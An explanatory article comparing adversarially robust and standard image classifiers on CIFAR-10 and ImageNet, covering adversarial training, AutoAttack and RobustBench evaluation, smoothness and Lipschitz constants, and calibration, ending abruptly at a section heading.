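# How adversarially robust models differ from standard models in distribution shift, calibration, out-of-distribution detection, fairness, privacy and smoothness

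## What is a robust model, and how is it compared with a standard one?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately makes a small change to its input. Research on it began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks with high accuracy on ordinary photographs misclassify altered copies that look unchanged to a person. The most successful remedy so far is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that an attack has altered. A robust model is one trained this way, while a standard model has had only ordinary training.

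The two kinds of model also differ in ways unrelated to attackers. Researchers have measured how robust models perform on blurred or otherwise shifted images, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, whether unfamiliar inputs lower that confidence, how evenly accuracy is spread across classes, how much the models reveal about their training data, and how smoothly their outputs change as the input changes. Most of these measurements are of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

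### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier with weights θ turns an image x into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training lowers a loss L(x, y; θ), usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct label y a high probability.

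These networks tolerate a good deal of random noise but are more sensitive to changes aimed at a particular model. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for virtually any image, the border between two predicted classes lies very close in some direction, and a tiny step in that direction changes the prediction. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the model misclassifies, where the perturbation δ stays within a stated limit.

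The limit is part of the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Two threat models dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") threat model limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255, so each red, green or blue value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8. The ℓ2 threat model limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²), where δᵢ is the change in the i-th value. The usual ε is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of that length can move a single value by half its range, but if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each by only about 2.3 steps out of 255.

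In *RobustBench*, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. They acknowledge that withstanding small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For instance, a slight rotation of the image falls outside both threat models.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

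### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over N training images small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the limit, and the outer minimum fits the weights to it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in 2017 Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an approach the field then followed. One training step under the ℓ∞ limit runs as follows.

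1. Take a batch of images and start each δ at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓL).
4. Project the result back into the allowed set, by clipping every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε and every pixel to its valid range.
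5. Repeat the gradient, the move and the clipping several times, often ten.
6. Update the weights once, as in ordinary training, on the perturbed batch with its original labels.

Ignoring the random start, if a pixel value starts at 100, α is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four moves and clipping keeps it there. A training step with ten such moves takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

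TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

L(x, y; θ) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the model's vector of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Only the clean-image term uses the correct label. The other term penalises any change in the output between the clean and the perturbed image, whether or not the model classified the clean image correctly, so the attack inside the training loop searches for the δ that changes the output most.

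The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Raising it should increase robust accuracy and reduce clean accuracy, but robust accuracy does not always improve. Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on one CIFAR-10 model in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy fell from 71.22% to 70.69%.

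### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A model is robust on an image if it correctly classifies every perturbed version within the limit. Checking them all is computationally intractable (for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, the problem is NP-hard even with a single-layer network), so an attack searches for an adversarial example instead. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. Certified methods prove that no perturbation within the limit can cause an error, but the lower bounds they give are often far too low to be informative.

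The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. A model can make the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanish simply by scaling up its logits, and this ratio does not depend on their scale.
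- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, where the two PGD variants look for the largest loss within the limit.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, so it can succeed where a model's gradients are misleading.

Croce and colleagues distribute a 50-image demonstration of the sequence with their software. The model classified 46 of the clean images correctly. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of those and APGD-DLR on one more, which left a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under plain PGD. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB from the sequence because it posed no threat to the models tested.

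AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. One defence, which uses the k-winners-take-all activation function, had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, but Square Attack with 30 random restarts reduced it to 7.40%. A more recent example is MeanSparse, an add-on to an already robust network. On the RobustBench leaderboard, it appears to raise the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack adapted to the add-on, accuracy falls to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

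### The design of RobustBench

RobustBench, published in its final form in 2021, was a response to this history of inflated claims. Its leaderboard restricts which models can enter, with the aim of making one standard evaluation trustworthy. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero with respect to its input, since a gradient-based attack gets no useful gradient from a defence that rounds pixel values coarsely. It must be deterministic, because a randomised model can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. It must also not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, which makes gradients very slow to compute. Defences that break these rules often make the usual attacks fail without becoming much harder to fool. RobustBench acknowledges that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They exclude some randomised defences with real merits, so the benchmark's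 findings about "robust models" apply to deterministic networks, most of them adversarially trained.

The team reruns AutoAttack on each submission. It attaches a warning when Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign that the gradients may be misleading. It also records any stronger attack that outsiders report.

Alongside the leaderboard, Croce and colleagues released more than 80 of the models in one library, which made it easy to load dozens of robust models and measure properties other than robustness. They measured six: accuracy under distribution shift, calibration, out-of-distribution detection, fairness across classes, privacy leakage and smoothness. They also examined whether attacks on one model transfer to another. Most of this analysis covers ℓ∞-robust models on CIFAR-10, all of them variants of two related convolutional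 architectures, ResNet and WideResNet.

### The state of the art and its price

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard under the ℓ∞ limit was a WideResNet that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a June 2026 preprint, still ranks it first. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 87.14% and 44.04%. Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy than the top model, 95.76% and 74.97%, for a large vision transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. Those figures come from their own run of AutoAttack, and the leaderboard did not list their model.

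On ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ limit is tighter, at 4/255. The best model under this limit in Croce and colleagues' tables is Swin-L, another large transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. Under the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, the best model reaches 95.54% clean and 84.97% robust accuracy.

Robustness papers usually compare such figures with those of earlier robust models, which doesn't show how much clean accuracy is lost relative to a standard model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) set out to measure this loss for 186 RobustBench models by looking up the clean accuracy of a standard model with the same architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ setting, 3.50 in the ℓ2 setting, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes.

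These averages are approximate. For about half of the models, nobody had published a standard result for the exact architecture, so Bunzel substituted a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points, while the CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly. The reference figures also come from different papers and training recipes. Still, the robust model does better in only two of the matched comparisons, by 0.4 points or less in each, and no plausible correction would turn an average gap of seven or eight points into a gain.

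Researchers still disagree about whether robust models must lose some standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that standard and robust accuracy inherently conflict, while Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile them. So far, the loss has shrunk but not disappeared.

### Two comparisons that can disagree

The effect of robustness can be studied by comparing robust models with a standard model, or by comparing more robust models with less robust ones. These comparisons can give very different answers, as the clean accuracy of the four models below shows. All four use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. The figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the robust models are from Hendrycks and colleagues (2019), Carmon and colleagues (2019) and Wang and colleagues (2023).

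| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.78% | 0.00% | none |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.11% | 54.92% | real images |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | real images |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44% | 67.31% | 20 million synthetic images |

The three robust models in the table are all less accurate on clean images than the standard one, by between 2.3 and 7.7 points. Among those three, clean accuracy rises steadily with robust accuracy. Whether robustness appears to lower or raise clean accuracy therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the standard model. The upward trend among the robust models does not mean that robust training improves clean accuracy over standard training.

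The same problem arises with every other property. Forty robust models may show a trend towards better behaviour even though all forty behave worse than the standard model, or the reverse. For some measures, only one of the comparisons is possible. For example, the unevenness of robust accuracy across classes is meaningless for a standard model whose robust accuracy is zero in every class.

### What else differs between the models

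Neither comparison isolates robustness, because models on a leaderboard differ in many other ways, and training data is probably the largest confounder. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer with the same defence on CIFAR-10 images alone and on a mixture that was 90% synthetic images from a generative model. The change of data raised clean accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40%, and robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 56.85% to 73.77%. This explains much of the upward trend in the table above, where the most robust model also had millions of extra training images. The leaderboard can obscure this effect because its "extra data" column does not count synthetic images. It lists the top entry, which used 300 million of them, as having no extra data.

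Differences in architecture can reverse the result of a comparison between robust and standard models. The only standard model in the ImageNet tables is a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy. A robust ResNet-50 in the same tables reaches 64.02%, which is 12.5 points lower. The robust Swin-L reaches 78.62%, but its advantage over the standard ResNet-50 comes from being a larger and newer network, not from its defence.

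Training details also matter, even when they barely change the headline accuracy figures. Robust accuracy on test images tends to peak and then decline in long training runs, so many teams stop early. Wang and colleagues held back 1,024 training images and kept the version of the model that did best on them under attack, whereas Wu and colleagues kept the last version. Early stopping narrows the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, and that gap bears directly on how much a model reveals about its training data. Label smoothing trains a model to be slightly less than fully certain, so it can change calibration considerably, although varying its strength changed robust accuracy by only about half a point in Wu and colleagues' tests.

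Robust models' lower clean accuracy confounds comparisons under distribution shift. A model that is seven points less accurate on ordinary images will usually be less accurate on blurred ones too, even if it isn't especially sensitive to blur. Raw accuracy on shifted data therefore combines the effect of the shift with the existing accuracy gap.

The choice of baseline also affects the comparison. RobustBench compares its dozens of robust CIFAR-10 models with a single standard model, a WideResNet-28-10. Standard models can differ from each other in confidence or smoothness, so with only one of them, readers can't tell how much of a gap comes from adversarial training and how much from that particular network. In Bunzel's results, robust ImageNet models score on average 8.52 points lower than standard models of the same architecture, but 17.88 points lower than the best standard model on record.

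## Are robust models smoother?

Of the properties RobustBench examined, smoothness is the most closely related to robustness. A model is smooth near an image if small changes to the pixels cause only small changes in its output, so we would expect models whose predictions survive attacks to be smoother. Measurements show that robust models are much smoother than standard ones, but it is harder to establish how much of their robustness comes from smoothness.

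### What smoothness means

The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. A lower value means a smoother model. The constant can be global, covering all possible inputs, or local, covering only inputs near a given image.

The local constant is the useful one for robustness because an attacker has to stay near the original image, so it doesn't matter how steep the function is elsewhere, as *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out. Global constants can also become meaningless in deep networks. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) shows that normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside a network and are standard in ResNets, can make the constant grow exponentially even under tight control of each layer. But computing a local constant exactly is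 intractable, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so published values are estimates or bounds.

Researchers use the term "loss landscape" when describing two different properties: smoothness in the input, measured by changing the image while the weights stay fixed, and flatness in the weights, measured by changing the weights while the images stay fixed. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) defines a minimum as Δ-flat if the training loss stays the same whenever the weights move by a distance of at most Δ. The results below all concern smoothness in the input, because an attacker changes the image and not the weights.

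### A linear example

Suppose a model computes a single score, w·x, by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class, which changes the score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

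If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of size 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 30.72, which is the score's Lipschitz constant. With ε = 8/255, the score can move by at most 0.96, so an attacker can flip the prediction on an image with a score of 0.5 but not on one with a score of 1.5. With random noise of the same size per pixel, most of the contributions cancel out and the score typically moves by less than 0.02, so a model can tolerate noise and still be easy to attack.

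With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up. If L bounds how fast any logit can change, the attacker can lower the top logit and raise a rival by at most Lε each. The decision is therefore provably robust if the margin exceeds 2Lε, a condition that *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states for general ℓp limits. L is the same everywhere in a linear model but varies from image to image in a neural network.

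### RobustBench's measurements

Croce and colleagues estimated the local constant around 256 images and took the average:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over x₁, x₂ within ε of xᵢ of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₁ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ ]

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change in any pixel value. The search for the steepest pair of points used a procedure like PGD, with 50 steps of size ε/5 and the usual ε of 8/255. Such a search can miss the steepest pair, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. A model with misleading gradients could look smoother than it is, just as it can look more robust.

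Because the team had the models' weights, it could also measure smoothness up to any layer by stopping the computation partway. It did this for the ℓ∞-robust models with the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, and the standard model was less smooth than all of them at every layer. In a larger set of robust models with various architectures, those with higher robust accuracy clearly tended to have a lower constant at the output, meaning they were smoother. The comparison with the standard model and the comparison among robust models therefore agree here.

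The two most robust WideResNet-28-10 models, by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, were the only exception. They were the smoothest at the output, but in the middle layers only the standard model was less smooth. Croce and colleagues suggest that the activation function may be responsible. These two models use Swish, a smooth curve, while the others use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A different activation function can change the scale of a layer's values, and later layers can undo this before the output.

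### Why the scale of the outputs matters

The raw constant has a basic flaw, because it depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a model's logits by ten makes it ten times smoother by this measure, but the largest logit is still the largest, so every prediction stays the same, on clean and on attacked images alike. Take a margin of 2 and an L of 30. The guarantee holds for perturbations smaller than 2/(2 × 30), or about 0.033, slightly more than 8/255. After the division, the margin is 0.2 and L is 3, which gives exactly the same radius. (The division does change the model's confidence, and *LiST* (2026) uses this link between temperature and the Lipschitz constant to improve calibration.)

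Croce and colleagues therefore also computed an "angular" constant, dividing each output vector by its Euclidean length before comparing the two. This constant measures only changes in the vector's direction, so multiplying all the outputs by a positive number does not affect it. The robust models' angular constants were all within the same order of magnitude at every layer, which means the anomaly in the middle layers was largely due to the scale of the outputs.

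The angular constant is an imperfect substitute because adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes any two output vectors point in almost the same direction, so the model looks very smooth. Neither constant accounts for the margin. The trend across architectures also appears to be based on the raw constant. If so, some of it could reflect robust models having smaller logits.

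### Separated classes and smooth classifiers

RobustBench's analysis was partly a check on *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues asked whether a smooth classifier could in principle be both robust and accurate. This is impossible if images from different classes are so close together that the same perturbed image could have come from either. The team measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such ℓ∞ distance was 0.212, more than three times the 0.062 needed for a perturbation limit of 0.031. The classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet were also far enough apart, once the team set aside a handful of duplicate and very noisy images.

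The proof constructs a suitable classifier. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest fᵢ(x).

1. For an unmodified image, the value for the correct class is 0 and every other value is at least 2.
2. Moving the image by at most r changes each distance by at most r, and so each value by at most 1.
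3. The correct class's value is then at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so the prediction holds (a tie is possible only at the very edge).

This function has a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r, perfect accuracy, and perfect robustness up to r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets. Tsipras and colleagues argued for an inherent trade-off using a mathematical example in which the classes overlap.

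The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to find it from a training set, because the construction uses every possible member of each class. Separation is also a fairly weak condition. Two images count as 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is nearly always true of two unrelated photographs.

Yang and colleagues then measured the smoothness of networks trained with existing methods. Their formula differs slightly from RobustBench's because one of the two points is always the original image. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under a ten-step PGD attack. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes at the training images, and locally linear regularisation penalises departures from a straight line near those images.

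| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

The standard model's constant is 16 times that of the adversarially trained model and 33 times that of the TRADES model with β = 6. Within the perturbation limit, the standard model's logits can move by a total of about 13 on an average image, compared with about 0.4 for the TRADES model. Some of this difference is by design, since TRADES directly penalises changes in the output.

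The table also shows that smoothness alone doesn't determine robustness. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant, but the TRADES model has twice the robust accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, the less smooth of the two models is more robust. Gradient regularisation gave a constant of 887 and robust accuracy of 62.14%, while TRADES with β = 1 gave a constant of 2,145 and robust accuracy of 79.90%.

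Yang and colleagues point to poor generalization as the reason robust methods lose accuracy even when smooth and accurate classifiers exist. The adversarially trained model got 99.84% of its clean training images right, 16 points more than on test images, while the standard model's gap was 6 points. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the constant of the β = 6 model from 13.05 to 8.13 and raised its robust accuracy to 52.32%. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout slightly reduced both smoothness and robust accuracy.

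### Does smoothness cause robustness?

A correlation across training methods doesn't show that smoothness causes robustness, because adversarial training might produce smoothness as a side effect. A better test is to train for smoothness directly, without adversarial examples, and see whether the model becomes robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) did this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by training for low curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the image changes.

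High curvature in the loss brings adversarial examples closer to the original image. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the model makes an error, and the slope of the loss at the image is 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker must move a distance of 1. If the curvature is 4, a move of r raises the loss by r + 2r², so a distance of 0.5 is enough.

They first confirmed that adversarial training lowers curvature. When they fine-tuned a standard ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, the curvature of the loss around test images dropped sharply. The effect also shows in the model's accuracy under attacks with different numbers of steps, all at ε = 4/255. The original network kept 38.0% accuracy under a single gradient step but only 0.2% under 20 steps, because the slope at the image is a poor guide to a strongly curved surface. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%,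 because one step is almost as effective as 20 when the surface has little curvature.

The reverse experiment is to smooth the loss directly and measure whether the model becomes more robust. The regulariser CURE does this by penalising the difference between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient a short distance away, without ever training the model to classify an adversarial example correctly. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a WideResNet-28-10 went from 0.0% to 41.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. An attack that uses no gradients did no better against it, which is some evidence that the robustness was real. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists a curvature-regularised model at 38.50%, about 5.5 points below the adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues.

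This is good evidence that lower curvature produces robustness, and that smoothing alone could achieve most of what adversarial training achieved in 2018. It doesn't explain the remaining gap, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute to either higher-order effects or imperfect tuning. CURE also reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did on the WideResNet (83.1% compared with 87.3%), though not on the ResNet-18.

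Later work has strengthened the case that smoothness causes robustness. Penalising the gradient alone had worked poorly on CIFAR-10, but *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied this penalty to a Swin transformer on ImageNet, training only on unmodified images. The model became substantially robust and had slightly better clean accuracy than state-of-the-art adversarial training. Training took 60% of the computation needed for adversarial training with three attack steps. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks that both reach about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 15.2 loses accuracy more slowly as an ℓ2 attack grows than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. However, the two networks also used different optimisers, and both are far less accurate than leaderboard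 models.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) addresses the weakness of search-based estimates by computing certified upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. It tested two small networks, one trained conventionally and one trained for robustness, both at least 98% accurate. The bounds were consistent with how often ℓ2 attacks succeeded. None of these three studies repeats RobustBench's layer-by-layer comparison on the current top models, so that result is still based on networks from 2021 and earlier.

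However, robustness does not strictly require smoothness. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives a counterexample in which a classifier jumps from one label to the other exactly halfway between two training points from different classes. The slope at the jump is infinite, yet each point is as far from the boundary as it could be. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) similarly objects to deriving a classifier's robustness from Lipschitz constants, because predicted labels always change in jumps, and uses the distance to the decision boundary instead. The objection is right about labels, but logits do change continuously, and a low Lipschitz constant together with a sufficient margin guarantees robustness. A high constant doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable.

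### Gradients that look meaningful to people

A Lipschitz constant also does not capture the direction in which a model is sensitive. The gradient of an output with respect to the pixels shows how strongly each pixel affects that output. Displayed as an image, the gradient usually looks like noise for a standard model but tends to trace the object for a robust one, a phenomenon known as perceptually aligned gradients.

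Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that contains realistic images, to explain why robust models' gradients look like parts of such images. Some small changes to an image stay on the manifold, such as a slightly different ear on a cat, but most leave it and look like static. If changes off the manifold barely affect a model's output, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the manifold, so it looks like part of a realistic image. They prove that, for very small noise, being robust to changes off the manifold is equivalent to having gradients that lie along it.

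Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why sensitivity off the manifold should disappear first. They argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, but can lose its sensitivity to static without becoming less accurate. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof, but their experiments support the argument. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with three robust methods at many strengths, and compared each model's gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more probable.

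As training strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's. Past a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less meaningful again. A smoother model is therefore not always better. Yang and colleagues had already found the same pattern in their smaller MNIST network, where raising β from 3 to 6 cut the Lipschitz constant from 7.83 to 2.87 but lowered robust accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%.

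The relationship also seems to work in the other direction. Srinivas and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ganz and colleagues, who trained models to have perceptually aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust. Following such gradients step by step can also make a robust classifier generate crude images, which is relevant to whether an attacker can reconstruct its training images.

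## Are robust models better calibrated?

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly classifies about 80% of the images on which it is 80% confident. When people use confidence to decide which predictions to check by hand, overconfidence can cause them to miss mistakes, and underconfidence can cause them to check correct predictions unnecessarily.

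On CIFAR-10, robust models are usually underconfident, and most are much worse calibrated than a standard model by the most common measure. They are also less confident than standard models when they are wrong, which is why some researchers have described them as better calibrated. The two findings are compatible because the calibration measure covers all predictions, not just the wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error

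The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the N images:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
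|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 80–100% | 500 | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 3 points |

This model is underconfident in every bin, so its ECE of 13% equals the difference between its overall accuracy (89%) and its average confidence (76%). If some bins were overconfident, the ECE would be larger than this difference, because overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel out in the overall averages but not in the ECE.

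A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, so this needs to be measured separately. For example, a model that is right 89% of the time and reports 89% confidence on every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits z of a trained model by one number T before the softmax:

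p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above one lowers confidence and a temperature below one raises it. For example, a model with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes is 67% confident in the first class at T = 1, 51% at T = 2 and 87% at T = 0.5. The first class has the highest probability at every temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

The best temperature T also shows the direction of a model's miscalibration. If T is below one, the model was underconfident before scaling. Croce and colleagues searched for the temperature with the lowest ECE, using 15 equal-width bins and trying every value from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001, along with the reciprocals of those values. Researchers more often minimise the cross-entropy, because its gradient is easy to compute, but a grid search can minimise the ECE directly because there is only one number to choose.

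### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

The RobustBench analysis does not explain the underconfidence, but the training objective suggests a reason. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. In adversarial training, the model trains on attacked images, which it often misclassifies, so it learns a confidence that matches its accuracy under attack. It is more accurate on clean images, but because it is smooth, its confidence on them is not very different and is therefore too low.

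Suppose a two-class model has the same confidence on every image and classifies 60% of attacked images and 87% of clean ones correctly. On attacked images, its average loss is 0.67 if it is 60% confident and 0.90 if it is 87% confident, so training favours 60%. With 60% confidence on clean images, the model is underconfident by 27 percentage points. TRADES also encourages underconfidence on clean images, since it penalises any difference between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

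If this account is right, temperature scaling cannot calibrate the model on both clean and attacked images with a single temperature. Sharpening the model until it is 87% confident fixes its calibration on clean images. But a smooth model will then also be close to 87% confident on attacked images, where it is right only 60% of the time. Testing only on clean images would miss this overconfidence.

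The account can't be complete, because confidence depends on accuracy during training. A model that has partly memorised its attacked training images will be more confident than its test results justify. Label smoothing also lowers confidence, for reasons unrelated to attacks. Robust models differ in how much they memorise and in their use of label smoothing, so their underconfidence varies a good deal, as we should expect.

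### RobustBench's measurements

In 2021, Croce and colleagues measured the ECE of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models in their library on clean images. It averaged 21%, compared with 4% for the standard model. Most of the robust models had a best temperature below one, which means they were underconfident. The only overconfident models were the standard model and one by Ding and colleagues, whose method maximises each image's distance from the decision boundary instead of training with one fixed perturbation limit.

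Temperature scaling removed much of the calibration difference between robust and standard models but not all of it. This is unsurprising, because a single temperature can't correct a gap between confidence and accuracy that varies from bin to bin. Croce and colleagues conclude that it is worth adding calibration techniques to robust training. They compare robust models with a standard one and describe no trend in calibration between more and less robust models.

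Their summary of ℓ2-robust models sounds more favourable than the detailed results. In the main text, they note that these models can be better calibrated than the standard one by default, but that the advantage disappears after rescaling. In the appendix, however, most ℓ2 models are underconfident too, and worse calibrated than the standard model both before and after rescaling. Only two beat it, each in only one of these conditions. Before rescaling, a model by Engstrom and colleagues had an ECE of 1.41%, against 3.71% for the standard model. After rescaling, one by Gowal and colleagues had 1.00%, against 1.11%. The second difference is weak evidence because it is small and there is only one standard model to compare with.

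The Engstrom model also fits the explanation above poorly. Its robust accuracy (69.24%) is more than 21 points below its clean accuracy (90.83%), yet its confidence on clean images is almost exactly right. Memorisation of the training images might explain this, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

### The model with an error of 70%

An ℓ∞ model by Pang and colleagues (2020) had an ECE of 70% before rescaling. Its clean accuracy is 85.14%, so if it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence must be about 15%, compared with the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would justify.

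The architecture is probably the cause. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, noticed that this model was far less confident than most others, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The same architecture was also unusually unconfident when they trained it without adversarial examples. It uses hypersphere embedding, which normalises both the features and the weights of the final layer.

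Normalisation of this kind can produce very low confidence because it limits the range of the logits. If the features and the weights both have length one, each logit is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. Even if the correct class scored 1 and the nine others all scored −1, the softmax would give the correct class only 45%. Realistic scores are much closer together, so the confidence is much lower. Dividing the logits by a temperature well below one would scale them up and restore ordinary confidence.

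The 70% is therefore a poor guide to what adversarial training does, but it barely affects the average of 21%. If that average covers all 39 ℓ∞ models in the library, leaving this model out lowers it by little more than a percentage point.

### Less overconfident but worse calibrated

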